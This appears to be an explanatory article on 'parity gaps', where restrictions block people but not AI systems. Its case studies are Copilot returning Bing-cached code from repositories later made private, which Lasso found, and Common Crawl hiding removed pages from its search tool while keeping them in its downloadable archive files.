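# When a restriction stops people but not AI systems from reaching the same resource

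## How people and AI systems reach the same resource

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may read, change or use information. An organisation controls access when it locks a file, takes down a web page, removes a former employee from a shared folder or switches off a feature. For decades, nearly all requests for access came from people looking at a screen or from programs set up for one narrow job. AI assistants and agents are a newer source of requests. They answer questions using whatever they can fetch, and they often fetch it by a route no person would take.

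A restriction can stop everyone who tries to open a document and still leave an AI system able to read it and repeat its contents. The underlying fault is about as old as shared computers, but the problem drew wide notice in early 2025, when Microsoft's Copilot assistant was found to return material from code repositories that their owners had since made private. Copilot got the material from pages saved by the Bing search engine.

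A *resource* is whatever the restriction protects, such as a file, a web page, a code repository, or a capability of a model. An *access path* is one complete route to a resource. It consists of the client (the software that makes the request), the identity the client acts under, the interface it calls, and the copy of the resource it reads. Changing any one of these creates a different path, which may meet a different check or none.

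### One document, four routes

A hypothetical company keeps a memo on next year's salary bands in its online document store. Only the personnel department may read it. There are at least four ways to reach the text.

| Route | Client | Identity | Interface | Copy read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a browser | Web browser | The person's own account | Web page | The original |
| Assistant with an index | Retrieval software | An application account when copying, the asker's account when answering | Search index | The indexed copy, as of the last sync |
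| Program calling an API | Script or connector | A user's delegated permission, or a service account | API | The original, fetched live |
| Agent operating a browser | Browser under a model's control | Usually the user's signed-in session | Web page | The original, as the page delivers it |

The most familiar route is through a browser. A clerk signs in and the browser requests a memo from the server, which checks whether the clerk's account is on the memo's access control list, the list of accounts that may open it. If an administrator removes the clerk from that list at 10:00, a request at 10:01 should fail.

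The assistant's route has two stages, which may be hours apart. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* describes them for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in the company's office software. First, a *synced connector* crawls the outside source and puts each item into Microsoft's index, together with metadata such as the title and a copy of the item's access control list. The connector does this under an application registration, without using any employee's account. Later, when somebody asks a question, the software searches the index without needing to return to the document store, and shows only the items that the copied list allows that person to see. Microsoft promises that users see only what they may see in the source system. That holds as long as the copied list matches the source, and the connector checks for changes only periodically, at a frequency an administrator can set.

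An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a system accepts from other programs. A payroll script might call the document store's API every night to read the memo. The script's access depends on the identity it uses. Many such scripts run under a service account, which belongs to a program and often has broad rights, so removing one clerk from the memo's list doesn't change what the script can read. If the script gives its results to whoever asks, the clerk can still get the memo through it. With delegated permission, the program instead acts with the rights of the person it serves. Microsoft's *federated connectors* work this way. They query the source on behalf of the signed-in user and fetch content live through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data. They became generally available in late April 2026, according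 to the Microsoft notice in itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

An agent operating a browser is an exception because it uses the same page as the clerk. A model reads the page, decides where to click and types into forms, usually in a session where the user has already signed in. The server may be unable to tell the agent from the clerk. But the agent may not see what the clerk sees, because many agents read the text and structure behind the page as well as, or instead of, the picture on the screen. The page is a *human-facing path* when the clerk uses it and part of a *model-facing path* when the agent does.

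On the open web, where nobody signs in, access rules are based largely on the client requesting the page, whereas inside a company they can be based on the user's identity. A site owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors, by name, which pages to leave alone. OpenAI has at least three such clients. It uses one crawler for search results (OAI-SearchBot) and another for training data (GPTBot), and a site can admit either without the other. If a site admits both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. The third client, ChatGPT-User, fetches pages when a user's request requires it. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed the language that had made this client subject to robots.txt.

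### Where the check happens

A *restriction* is any measure meant to stop access or use, such as a takedown, permission change, policy, filter or software patch. To have any effect, it needs an *enforcement point*, a place in the system that checks requests against the rule and can refuse them.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the standard picture of this. To keep users' information separate on a shared computer, it proposes an impenetrable wall around each object that needs separate protection, with one door and a guard at the door. An enforcement point is the place where the guard stands. The guard demands a match between something he knows and something the visitor has.

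The restriction on the salary memo could be applied at the stored file, the API, the index or the screen. A restriction at the stored file covers every path that reads the original, including paths nobody has built yet, while one at the screen covers only the screen. However strict it is, a restriction on the original doesn't protect the copy in the index, which needs its own.

A *parity gap* exists when a restriction holds on one access path and fails on another path to the same resource. For a resource *r*, a restriction *R* and a set of paths *P*:

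> There is a parity gap if *R* denies *r*, and there is some path *p* in *P* that still returns *r*.

"*R* denies *r*" means that *R* now blocks at least one path to *r*. If no path is blocked, the restriction has failed, which is easy to notice. The denial must also apply to a particular person. If *R* stops the clerk from reading a memo and an assistant then gives it to the head of personnel, nothing has gone wrong, so any comparison between paths must keep the person behind the request the same.

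The word "some" makes a gap easier to prove than parity. One successful retrieval establishes a gap, while parity requires a refusal on every path in *P*. If a path is missing from *P*, a leaking system can look sound. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same difficulty in security generally, and called preventing all unauthorised use a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because one must show that every possible threat has been anticipated.

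"Returns" is ambiguous too. If the assistant never quotes the memo but tells the clerk that the top band rises by four per cent, it has surely returned the resource for the purpose of the restriction. Saltzer and Schroeder concentrated on direct access and mostly set aside indirect access, such as asking a database for the average of figures one may not see. They conceded that there seemed to be no conceptual reason to separate the two, although the mechanics differ. Access through a language model is normally indirect.

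The *time to parity* measures how long a gap lasts. It is the largest *t(p)* minus the smallest, where *t(p)* is the moment *R* takes effect on path *p*. If *R* blocks the clerk's access through the web page and the API starting at 10 a.m., and through the index starting at 4 p.m., the time to parity is six hours. If *R* never takes effect on one path, the time to parity is infinite.

### A fault older than AI

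Of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles for protection mechanisms, *complete mediation* bears most directly on parity gaps: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers the whole system, including start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If someone's authority changes, they wrote, the system must update those remembered results too. The copied access list in a search index is a remembered result of this kind.

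They illustrated the trouble that changing permissions cause with the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" To answer it, one must check whether O'Hara is on the file's list, whether O'Hara can change the list, whether O'Hara can change who may change the list, and so on. With AI products, one must also check whether O'Hara can put a question to a program that has access to file X.

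Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles help explain why gaps last. In arguing for simplicity, they observed that errors which open unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use, because normal users do not try improper paths. They also preferred systems that deny access by default and grant permission over systems that allow access by default and list exclusions. A mistake in granting permission tends to lock somebody out, and that person complains. Takedowns and blocks are exclusions, so a mistake in one lets somebody in, and nobody complains.

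AI assistants weaken the first of those observations. When a person asks an assistant an ordinary question, the retrieval software, not the person, selects the path. Normal use can therefore follow an improper path many times a day without anyone intending it, though people may not recognise that they should not have the answer.

Software engineers have long had names for these faults. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the recurring mistakes behind security flaws, turned twenty in 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). MITRE's *CWE-638*, which cites the 1975 paper, covers the failure to use complete mediation. This failure might let a user keep access to a critical resource after losing the right to it. A narrower entry, MITRE's *CWE-424*, covers products that do not protect all the paths to a restricted resource. Its example is a document-sharing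 tool that left hidden folders out of its listings but still answered direct requests for the files inside them.

The closest match to a parity gap is MITRE's *CWE-420*, "Unprotected Alternate Channel", which dates from 2006. It describes a product that protects its primary channel but gives another channel weaker protection. In one example, a program locks an account after repeated wrong passwords in the graphical interface, but not when the guesses arrive through the API. This example is based on an older flaw in the default installation of SAP R/3, a widely used business system, which is recorded in *CVE-2003-1035 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD. In another CWE-420 example, a register, which is a small storage cell in a chip, has a mirror at a second address. The chip checks writes to the first address only, so anyone who writes to the mirror can change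 the protected value.

MITRE notes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. Its *CWE VIEW* of weaknesses in AI products, added in April 2026, lists 17 entries and classes only four as specific to AI. The other entries include Missing Authorization, the class directly above CWE-638.

MITRE's description fits only in part, because it covers a single product and mostly concerns an adversary who attacks it. A parity gap can occur without an adversary, and its paths may run through several organisations. The organisation that imposes the restriction may then have no authority over the place where the restriction fails.

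### Four ways a gap arises

**A copy survives.** A museum deletes a web page that gave a donor's home address, but a search company saved the page the week before. An assistant that reads the saved version still gives out the address, because the deletion removed only the original. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder treated control over information after its release, or "putting strings on information", as a separate and more demanding level of protection. They found that few systems attempted it and that the mechanisms in those systems were incomplete.

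**A copied permission is out of date.** A hospital removes a contractor's access to the folder that holds its staff rota. The hospital's AI assistant refreshes its index overnight, so at noon the contractor can still ask it who is on duty and get an answer. Nurses still need the indexed copy of the rota, but its list of permitted readers is out of date. The *stale-permission window* is the time between a permission change at the source and its effect in the copy. It normally closes at the next successful sync, whereas a copy of a deleted page may remain until somebody removes it.

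**The check is only in the display.** A university hides the download button for an exam paper until the morning of the exam, but the server sends the file to any signed-in student whose software requests it. An agent that reads the page's code finds the link and follows it. MITRE's *CWE-602* describes the general error, in which a server relies on the client to protect it, and gives the example of an attacker who alters the client to get past the check. An AI client may not need to alter anything, because it never ran the code that hides the button. *CWE-288* describes a related assumption among web developers, that users can reach a program only through its "front" screen.

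**The rule does not cover every path.** A law firm decides that AI must not read client files and switches off the assistant in its word processor. The assistant in its email program is a separate product with its own setting, so it still summarises the same files when they arrive as attachments. Both products work as configured, but the firm's decision applied to all AI and the setting it changed controls only one assistant.

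A gap can have more than one of these causes at once. Suppose the museum's page had also been added to the index of its own staff assistant. Asking the search company to delete its saved version would take care of the public copy, but the staff assistant would keep giving out the address until its index was updated.

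## Microsoft Copilot and the Bing cache

In the Copilot case of early 2025, the surviving copy was a page that Bing had saved. The original was on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Microsoft owns GitHub, the Bing search engine and Copilot, the assistant that read the copy. Copilot here means Microsoft's public chat assistant, not the version in its office software.

A repository is a project's collection of code and documents, and its owner decides whether it is public or private. Once the owner makes it private or deletes it, GitHub shows outsiders a 404 error, the standard code for a page that cannot be found.

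In August 2024, researchers at Lasso, an Israeli company that sells security for generative AI, read a LinkedIn post claiming that OpenAI was training on private GitHub repositories and exposing their contents. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) describes their investigation. The repository they examined had once been public. GitHub now returned a 404 for it, but Bing still listed its pages. ChatGPT, which used Bing for web search, had no access to the code. When the researchers kept asking, it produced hypothetical content based on the repository's name, which a tester could easily mistake for a leak.

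The researchers then searched Bing for their own company and found one of Lasso's repositories, which had briefly been public by mistake before being made private again. ChatGPT sometimes confirmed that the repository existed but gave no data from it. Copilot returned actual content from the period when it was public. Lasso calls this "zombie data", which is data that its owner believes is private or deleted but that others can still reach.

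This is the strongest evidence in the case. Lasso owned the repository, so its staff could tell whether the content was real. The comparison with ChatGPT makes it less likely that Copilot's model had memorised the code in training, since both products used OpenAI's models and Bing's search. More likely, Copilot could read a saved copy that ChatGPT could not. But the researchers were working from outside Microsoft, and they wrote only that Copilot was "seemingly" retrieving a cached snapshot.

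### The entry, the page and the link

A search engine can hold an *index entry* for a web page, which records its address and enough about its content to match it to a search. It can also hold a *cached page*, a snapshot of the content when the crawler last retrieved it. Until late 2024, Bing's results included a *cached link*, a small arrow beside the address that opened the snapshot on a separate Microsoft domain, even when the original page had gone.

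Removing the link leaves the snapshot in place, and removing the snapshot can leave the page's entry in the index. Bing's staff were explaining this to website owners as early as 2009, when Yount's *How to remove URLs from our index* described two kinds of removal request. One removed the address from the index within 48 to 72 hours after the support team opened a ticket. The other deleted only the cached page, and suited a page that was still online but had changed. People often chose the cache request by mistake and wrote back a week or two later to ask why Bing still listed the page.

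ChatGPT's answers about Lasso's repository are consistent with access to only an index entry. With that alone, an assistant can confirm that the repository exists but has to make up any further details. Copilot's answers are consistent with access to the snapshot.

Microsoft later explained in general terms how its search index supports *grounding*, the supply of retrieved information on which an AI system bases its answer. According to its May 2026 post, *Evolving role of the index*, grounding uses the same crawlers and underlying infrastructure as ordinary search, with another layer on top. Under that design, the arrow was a feature of the results page, and removing it need not affect what the assistant can retrieve.

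The same post treats old content as an accuracy problem, because a stale fact can produce a wrong answer. Withdrawn code is a different problem, because Copilot's answer about Lasso's repository may have been accurate but should not have been available to strangers. Microsoft lists several things that an index for AI answers should measure, including freshness, faithfulness to the original and the handling of contradictions. The list does not include whether the publisher has withdrawn the page, although a good freshness check might catch some withdrawn pages by accident.

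### What Lasso counted

After finding one repository, Lasso automated the search. It used a public log of GitHub activity to list repositories that belonged to organisations and had been public at any point in 2024. It requested each one from GitHub and kept those that returned a 404. It then looked for cached pages of these repositories in Bing, extracted what it found, and scanned the text for secrets, such as access keys and tokens, and for the names of software packages that were not publicly available.

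The result was 20,580 repositories from 16,290 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, IBM, PayPal and Tencent. The scan found more than 300 secrets, for services such as GitHub, Hugging Face and OpenAI, and more than 100 internal packages. An attacker who knows an internal package's name can attempt an attack called dependency confusion by publishing a malicious package under the same name in a public catalogue. The company's software may then install that package instead of the internal one.

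All these figures describe what Lasso extracted from Bing's cache. Lasso demonstrated retrieval through Copilot on examples, but does not report asking Copilot about all 20,580 repositories. Much of the coverage treated everything in the cache as retrievable through Copilot. TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) reported that all of the more than 20,000 repositories still had data accessible through Copilot. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot* repeated this and raised the number of organisations to "tens of thousands". Lasso's own wording encouraged the confusion by describing the 16,290 organisations as affected by "the Wayback Copilot". Copilot could probably have returned many of the cached pages, since nothing suggests that Lasso's own repository was unusual, but nobody has published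 a measurement.

The figure of 20,580 is also not a count of leaks. The list covered every organisation's repository that was public at some time in 2024 and had since disappeared, so it would have included projects that their owners published on purpose and later retired. A surviving copy of such a project may do no harm. Lasso also didn't publish how many vanished repositories it checked, so the share that Bing had cached is unknown.

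It is also unclear how much of each repository was saved. Bing saves individual pages, and a repository can have thousands of them. A February press release from Lasso (2025) referred to "entire confidential archives", but the published counts aren't enough to determine how often a whole archive survived. If each of the 16,290 organisations had at least one of the 20,580 repositories, at most 4,290 organisations could have had more than one, so at least 12,000 had exactly one.

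The count of secrets is a closer measure of harm. There were roughly 1.5 for every hundred repositories, though one repository may hold several and some of the keys may already have stopped working. According to the press release, some of the credentials did allow unauthorised access to companies' systems. Amazon disputed its place on the list after publication, telling TechCrunch that the issue did not affect it. Lasso removed its references to Amazon's cloud business on legal advice but said it stood by the research.

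### "Low severity"

Lasso told Microsoft in November 2024 that Bing's cache and Copilot were exposing deleted and private repositories. It also contacted affected organisations and advised them to replace or revoke any exposed keys. Lasso wrote in its post that it had alerted all of them, but its co-founder Ophir Dror told TechCrunch that it had contacted those "severely affected".

According to Lasso, Microsoft rated the issue as low severity, citing its low impact, and considered the caching behaviour acceptable. Microsoft did not respond to TechCrunch's questions. The rating may help explain why the fix was not more thorough.

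There is a reasonable case for Microsoft's position. The pages were public when Bing's crawler read them, and anyone else could have copied them during that time. A company that has published a key has to replace it whatever Bing does. Lasso itself advises organisations to treat any data as compromised once it has been public, even for a moment. Website owners and the public also had a remedy. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* (2025) points people to a tool for requesting the removal of a dead page or an outdated cached copy, and commits Bing to removing results that expose login credentials once it has verified them.

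But a remedy that starts with a request helps only someone who knows that the copy exists. Lasso, a security company, found its own repository in Bing only because a stranger's LinkedIn post had prompted it to look. Microsoft's rating also seems to give little weight to the difference between the chance that someone copied a page while it was briefly exposed by mistake and a copy that a worldwide service keeps and makes available to anyone. With such a copy, an outsider who missed the original exposure could still profit from it months later.

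### The link goes and the copy stays

According to Lasso, Bing removed the cached link and Microsoft closed the cache domain to all users within two weeks of the report. The timing leaves some doubt about whether these changes were a direct response.

Microsoft gave a different reason in public. On December 11, 2024, Bing's team for website owners announced that it had removed the cache links that week. In the announcement, which appears in Neowin's *Microsoft follows Google's footsteps, removes cache links from Bing search results* (2024), the team said that many modern pages "aren't optimized for cache viewing" and did not mention security. Schwartz (2024), in *Bing officially removes cache link from search results*, reported that Fabrice Canel of Microsoft had confirmed the removal and that it followed months of testing. Canel had earlier confirmed the test in Search Engine Land's *Bing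 Search tests removing cache link*. Search Engine Roundtable lists coverage of that test under April 8, 2024, four months before Lasso's researchers read the LinkedIn post. Google had dropped its own cached link in February 2024.

So Microsoft would probably have removed the arrow anyway. Lasso's report may have sped up the removal, or it may have prompted Microsoft to close the domain, which Bing did not mention in its announcement. Lasso's press release dates the restriction on public access to the cache to January 2025, not December. Both dates could be right if Microsoft removed the links first and closed the domain some weeks later, but no source confirms that order.

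According to the announcement, site owners could also still use an inspection tool to see what Bing had crawled, which suggests that Bing kept the stored content after the links were gone.

Lasso tested Copilot again after the change and found that it could still reach cached data that people no longer could. Its example dates from January 14, 2025, about five weeks after Bing's announcement. Microsoft had taken legal action against a group it accused of building tools to get around the safety guardrails of its cloud AI service. The repository with the group's tool was no longer on GitHub and, according to TechCrunch, Microsoft had deleted it. Lasso could still use Copilot to get a list of the repository's files and the contents of the tool.

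This retest is somewhat weaker evidence than the original discovery because Lasso did not own the repository and does not describe checking Copilot's output against the original code. Copilot could have made up the contents, as ChatGPT had readily done for a repository it couldn't see, though a file listing together with working detail from the files would be a lot to invent. Lasso doesn't say how many other repositories it retested.

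If the finding is right, the change left only the AI system with a way around GitHub's refusal. Before December 2024, a person could get around it by clicking the arrow, and Copilot could by reading the snapshot. Dror complained to TechCrunch that he could not see the data by browsing the web, yet anyone in the world could get it by asking Copilot the right question. His complaint fits the situation after the change better than the one before it.

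The change also made the problem harder to notice. While the arrow existed, the owner of a private repository could click it and see what Bing had kept. The inspection tool doesn't replace the arrow because it is for the website's owner, which for a page on GitHub is GitHub, not the company whose code is on the page.

### Whether Microsoft deleted the copies

No public record shows whether Microsoft later purged the cached repositories or cut Copilot off from them. The copies may also have expired through routine crawling. The time to parity for these repositories therefore can't be calculated, because it isn't known when, or whether, the last path closed.

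Microsoft's guide to Bing, dated March 2025, still offered "outdated cache removal" three months after the cache links had gone. In December 2025 a user of Microsoft's support forum, synchropsy (2025), described trying to use the removal tool in *Bing Webmaster Content Removal Tool not working*. A website owner had deleted pages containing personal information, but the information still appeared in Bing's results. The old address now led to the site's home page, so the tool treated it as a working link and would accept only a cache request. That request required a word that appeared in the cached version but no longer appeared on the page. The user tried several, including unique personal details visible in the search results, and the tool rejected them all. The post had no replies, and one person's account can't show what Bing had stored, but the wording of the tool's messages suggests that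 Bing was still keeping cached versions a year after it stopped showing them.

Website owners did gain more control over what Copilot may use. Search Engine Journal reported that in February 2026 Microsoft rewrote its guidelines for site owners to explain how two existing tags, placed in a page's code, apply to AI answers. NOARCHIVE keeps the page's content out of Copilot's responses. NOCACHE limits Copilot to the page's address, its title and the short extract shown in search results.

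Neither tag would have helped the companies on Lasso's list much. A crawler has to read a page to find the tag, and a deleted repository has no page to read. While a repository is public, GitHub writes the page's HTML, so the repository's owner can't add the tag.

Microsoft's *Bing Introduces Support for the data-nosnippet HTML Attribute* describes a way for site owners to mark part of a page so that Bing leaves it out of both its search extracts and its AI answers. The GitHub case lacked a single instruction like this, covering both what people see and what Copilot tells them. But Bing still indexes the marked text, so the attribute hides the text without removing Bing's copy. Changes can take from a few seconds to a week to appear.

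### Which action closes which path

The table shows how each available action would have affected a repository that Bing had cached before its owner made it private. The entries are based on Lasso's view that Copilot was reading Bing's snapshot.

| Action | Page on GitHub | Snapshot through the cached link | Snapshot through Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner makes the repository private or deletes it | Closed | Open | Open |
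| Bing removes the link and closes the cache domain | No effect | Closed | Open |
| Bing deletes the cached page | No effect | Closed | Closed |
| Microsoft stops Copilot from using pages that now return a 404 | No effect | Open | Closed |
| Owner revokes an exposed key | No effect | Open, but the key is useless | Open, but the key is useless |

Once the repository is private, deleting the cached page is the only action here that closes both remaining paths. If Bing keeps the index entry, an assistant may still confirm that the repository exists, and the name alone can reveal information. The assistant may also invent the contents, as ChatGPT did. Removing the entry along with the snapshot avoids both problems, but it deletes only the copies that Bing holds.

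Microsoft could keep its cache if it checked the original address before each answer, though this would require an extra request for each source. The check could look for a 404 error, which Lasso's researchers used to find the vanished repositories. It would need to distinguish a page that its owner has withdrawn from one that is temporarily unreachable, since people used cached links partly to read sites whose servers were down. Servers normally report such outages with a different code, so the two can often be told apart. The check is less reliable on sites that redirect visitors to the home page when a page is gone, as in the forum user's case.

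Microsoft could in principle have done without the check for GitHub repositories. It owned GitHub, which could have notified Bing as soon as a repository's owner changed the setting.

Revoking exposed keys was the only effective step the affected companies could take without Microsoft's help. Source code can't be replaced like a key, so a company that had exposed its code had to wait for Bing to delete the copy.

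## Common Crawl: removed from the search tool, still in the archive

Bing saved web pages as a by-product of running a search engine, but Common Crawl saves them to give away. The American nonprofit, which has a small staff, has published a free archive of the public web for nearly two decades. Linguists, security researchers and companies that train large language models use the archive. According to Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, The New York Times said in its copyright suit against OpenAI that Common Crawl made up 60 per cent of the training mix for GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's models.

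Many publishers have asked Common Crawl to remove their articles. *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers* (Reisner, The Atlantic, November 2025) reported that the archive's search tool returned no results for some publishers whose articles were still in the files that AI developers download.

### From a web page to a training file

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, fetches billions of pages a month. The October 2026 crawl has 2.16 billion, according to Common Crawl. Common Crawl stores the web servers' responses in WARC (Web ARChive) files, a format that libraries and other archives also use. In an example listing from 2018, each file is a little over 900 megabytes. A file that size holds the responses for thousands of pages, one record after another. According to Common Crawl's *Get Started*, each crawl is also used to make WAT files, which hold metadata such as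 the links on a page, and WET files, which hold only the page's text.

Finding one page in files like these would be slow, so Common Crawl publishes an index with each crawl. Each line describes one capture of one page and gives the page's address, the time of capture, the name of the WARC file, and the record's position and length. In an example from Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index*, the record for a page starts 160,581,106 bytes into its file and is 12,695 bytes long. Software can use those numbers to fetch only that record. The search tool on Common Crawl's website reads the same index. A person chooses a crawl, types an address, and gets either the matching lines or a message that there are no captures.

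If Common Crawl deletes that line from the index, the search tool stops finding the page, but the 12,695 bytes stay in the archive.

An AI developer might never notice the missing line, because someone collecting text to train a model wants all the pages and doesn't need to look one up. Common Crawl publishes a list of all the files in each crawl, as Foppiano (2026) explains for the June 2026 crawl, and the developer can download them whole. Developers who want only text can download the WET files, which the index never covered. Skeptric's *Extracing Text, Metadata and Data from Common Crawl* notes that the index gives locations only for the WARC files.

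The search tool therefore mainly serves people and the bulk download mainly serves AI models, so a change to the index restricts only the search tool. Anyone may download the files, and a publisher with a programmer could search them, but a publisher checking whether its articles are gone will naturally try the search tool.

### "No captures"

The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its content in July 2023, according to the timeline in PPC Land's *News publishers target Common Crawl the AI training data backdoor* (2026). The Danish Rights Alliance, which acts for Danish media companies, began making requests a year later. Its *Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses’ content* (2024) announced in September 2024 that Common Crawl had stopped copying the sites of the Alliance's members. Common Crawl also agreed to review what it already held, with a view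 to removing the Danish material. That December, Common Crawl's attorney told the Alliance that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed".

Reisner compared the search tool's results with the archive. For nytimes.com, the tool returned "no captures" for crawls from 2013 to 2022, although the archive still held Times articles from that period. The tool gave the same kind of wrong result for more than 1,000 other domains. New crawls add files without changing the old ones, and the content files appeared not to have been modified since 2016. At least one publisher had taken the tool's result as proof that Common Crawl had removed its articles.

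The strongest evidence is that the articles are in the files, which doesn't depend on anyone's account of what Common Crawl did. Other people can also check the claim about 2016, because Common Crawl's storage lists a date beside each file. If the claim is right, no removal request made since 2023 had altered a content file by November 2025, and the attorney's 50 per cent must have referred to something else, perhaps to entries in the index. The count of 1,000 domains is less informative, because it doesn't by itself show how many of their owners had asked for removal, and some of the wrong results may have been ordinary faults in the index.

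### Common Crawl's reply

Common Crawl answered on the day the article appeared. In *Setting the Record Straight*, its executive director, Skrenta (2025), denied that it had lied to publishers, but he did not claim that the old files were free of their articles. He wrote that WARC is an immutable format and that Common Crawl cannot edit the files after publication "without breaking their integrity". When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public tools and indexes. He described this as standard practice in large-scale web archiving.

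Skrenta also denied that the search tool was deceptive. Common Crawl designed it for efficient search, not as legal confirmation that a page was gone. He wrote that a "no captures" result reflects how the index is generated, not what is stored. He added that a small team manages many petabytes of data, and that Common Crawl had never called the removal work instantaneous or complete.

The technical case is stronger than his short statement suggests. An index line locates a record by its position in a file, so removing one record moves every record after it and breaks all the lines that point to them, including those in indexes built by outsiders. The index also lists a checksum for each capture. This is a short code computed from the content, which lets users confirm that nothing has changed. Scientists who publish a result based on a crawl need others to be able to obtain the same data,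 and Common Crawl counts more than 10,000 research papers that cite its datasets.

A publisher's articles are also scattered across the archive's files. In an example from Common Crawl's documentation, two captures of the same page, taken two days apart in October 2025, are in different files. Removing a large newspaper from every crawl since 2013 could mean rewriting much of the archive.

Common Crawl could still remove the withdrawn pages by writing new versions of the files without them and rebuilding the indexes, and it could deal with every outstanding request in the same pass. This would take a great deal of computing, and researchers could no longer obtain exactly the data that earlier papers used. So "cannot" in Skrenta's reply seems to mean that removal would be expensive and would defeat one purpose of the archive. Those are serious reasons, but unlike a technical impossibility,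 they are open to argument from a publisher. Common Crawl's terms of use, as PPC Land quotes them, reserve the right to remove any crawled content "at any time and for any reason".

The appeal to standard practice has some support, because the Internet Archive does something similar. It runs the Wayback Machine, where people view old versions of web pages, and Internet Archive's *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?* invites owners to ask for their sites to be "excluded" from it. But people mainly use the Wayback Machine to look at one page at a time, so excluding a site there closes the path that most people use. Common Crawl's main product is its files, which still contain the sites removed from its search tool.

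### Agreed facts and open disputes

Reisner and Skrenta agree on the central fact that a page can remain in the archive after Common Crawl has acted on a request to remove it. Skrenta doesn't deny that the search tool returned "no captures" for pages in the archive, and he accepts that this result is not reliable evidence of what the archive holds. They disagree about whether the archive contains paywalled articles, because CCBot never runs the code that some sites use to check for a subscription.

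The main dispute is over whether Common Crawl misled publishers. Skrenta's two explanations of the search results are hard to reconcile. If Common Crawl removes an address from its index at a publisher's request, the "no captures" message results from a decision, not just from the way software generates indexes. The tool shows the same message for a page that the crawler never visited, so a publisher can't tell whether Common Crawl never had the page or has it but stopped listing it. A separate message, such as "withheld at the publisher's request", would have prevented the misunderstanding with little effort, though it would also have prompted questions about the files.

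The attorney's statement of December 2024 is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. The attorney said the deletion was half finished, but WARC files were as hard to edit then as in 2025. The attorney may have meant the index or been misinformed. The public record does not show that anyone intended to deceive the Danes, but they could reasonably have concluded from the statement that half of their articles were gone from the archive.

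On the same day as the Atlantic article and Skrenta's reply, the Dutch anti-piracy foundation BREIN announced that Common Crawl was removing more than two million Dutch news articles from its database. BREIN had requested this so that AI services could no longer train on them, according to Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands*. BREIN's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) instead says that Common Crawl "made two million unauthorised Dutch-language newspaper articles inaccessible". Skrenta had used the same word for what Common Crawl does to its tools and indexes. If Common Crawl changed only those for the Dutch publishers, developers can still train on the articles. BREIN does not describe any check of the files.

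Skrenta and the publishers also disagree about who is responsible. According to Tobitt, Skrenta told The Atlantic that publishers shouldn't have put their content on the internet if they didn't want it there. On that view, Common Crawl does publishers a favour when it removes their content, and need only do so as far as is practical. Lawyers for the trade body Digital Content Next (DCN) later wrote that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", which would mean that Common Crawl needed permission before it saved the page and is responsible for undoing the copying, however difficult that is.

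### The opt-out registry and the letters of 2026

Until late 2025, people who used the archive had no easy way to learn which publishers had objected. In March 2025, a user named Nayak started a forum thread, *Inquiry Regarding Missing Websites in Common Crawl*, to ask why some websites were missing. Greg Lindahl, Common Crawl's chief technology officer, replied that CCBot skips sites that block it in robots.txt and that users also "don't directly see" publishers who had sent legal letters.

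Common Crawl began publishing those names in September 2025 in what it calls an Opt-Out Registry, explaining that many of its downstream users were unaware of the legal notices (Common Crawl, 2025). The registry helps developers who want to respect publishers' wishes, but it doesn't enforce those wishes, because Common Crawl still supplies the listed publishers' old pages to developers who ignore the registry.

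On April 29, 2026, the News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, wrote to Common Crawl. Its *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* asks Common Crawl to delete content from its repository when a publisher requests it, to forbid AI uses in its terms, and to warn users of the registry that unauthorised use of listed content breaches those terms. According to PPC Land, some of the Alliance's members had sent removal requests more than two and a half years earlier without result. The existing terms did not forbid AI training, but they required users who trained AI on the archive to protect Common Crawl against any resulting legal claims. The letter also added publishers including CNN, NBC and USA Today to the registry, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

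DCN followed in June 2026 with a cease-and-desist letter telling Common Crawl to stop collecting DCN members' protected content and to remove what it already held. Those members include the Associated Press, The New York Times and Bloomberg, according to Search Engine Land's *Publishers push Common Crawl to stop collecting content for AI training*.

DCN's letter, which Tobitt quotes, alleges that in some instances Common Crawl confirmed it was complying and then, after long delays, blamed its failure to comply on the cost of solving technical problems. DCN's lawyers were considering whether such statements amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. If the allegation is accurate, Common Crawl itself had treated removal as a matter of cost. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

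Two days before Tobitt's article appeared, Skrenta (2026), in *Common Crawl Foundation*, told users that work on the registry was continuing. He also mentioned that Common Crawl was helping to develop a standard way for website owners to express preferences about the use of their content. Such a standard could help with future crawls, but it would affect pages saved in 2016 only if Common Crawl or its users applied newly stated preferences to them.

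Removing pages from the archive has meanwhile become harder. Common Crawl put its April 2026 crawl on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, as well as in its usual storage. A thorough removal now has to cover both places, three kinds of file and two separate indexes. Publishers would also struggle to check a removal by counting pages. Common Crawl (2026) explained in July that it is hard to tell how many of a website's pages it has collected, because the crawler returns less often to pages that rarely change and no single crawl shows the total.

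### Datasets and models made from the archive

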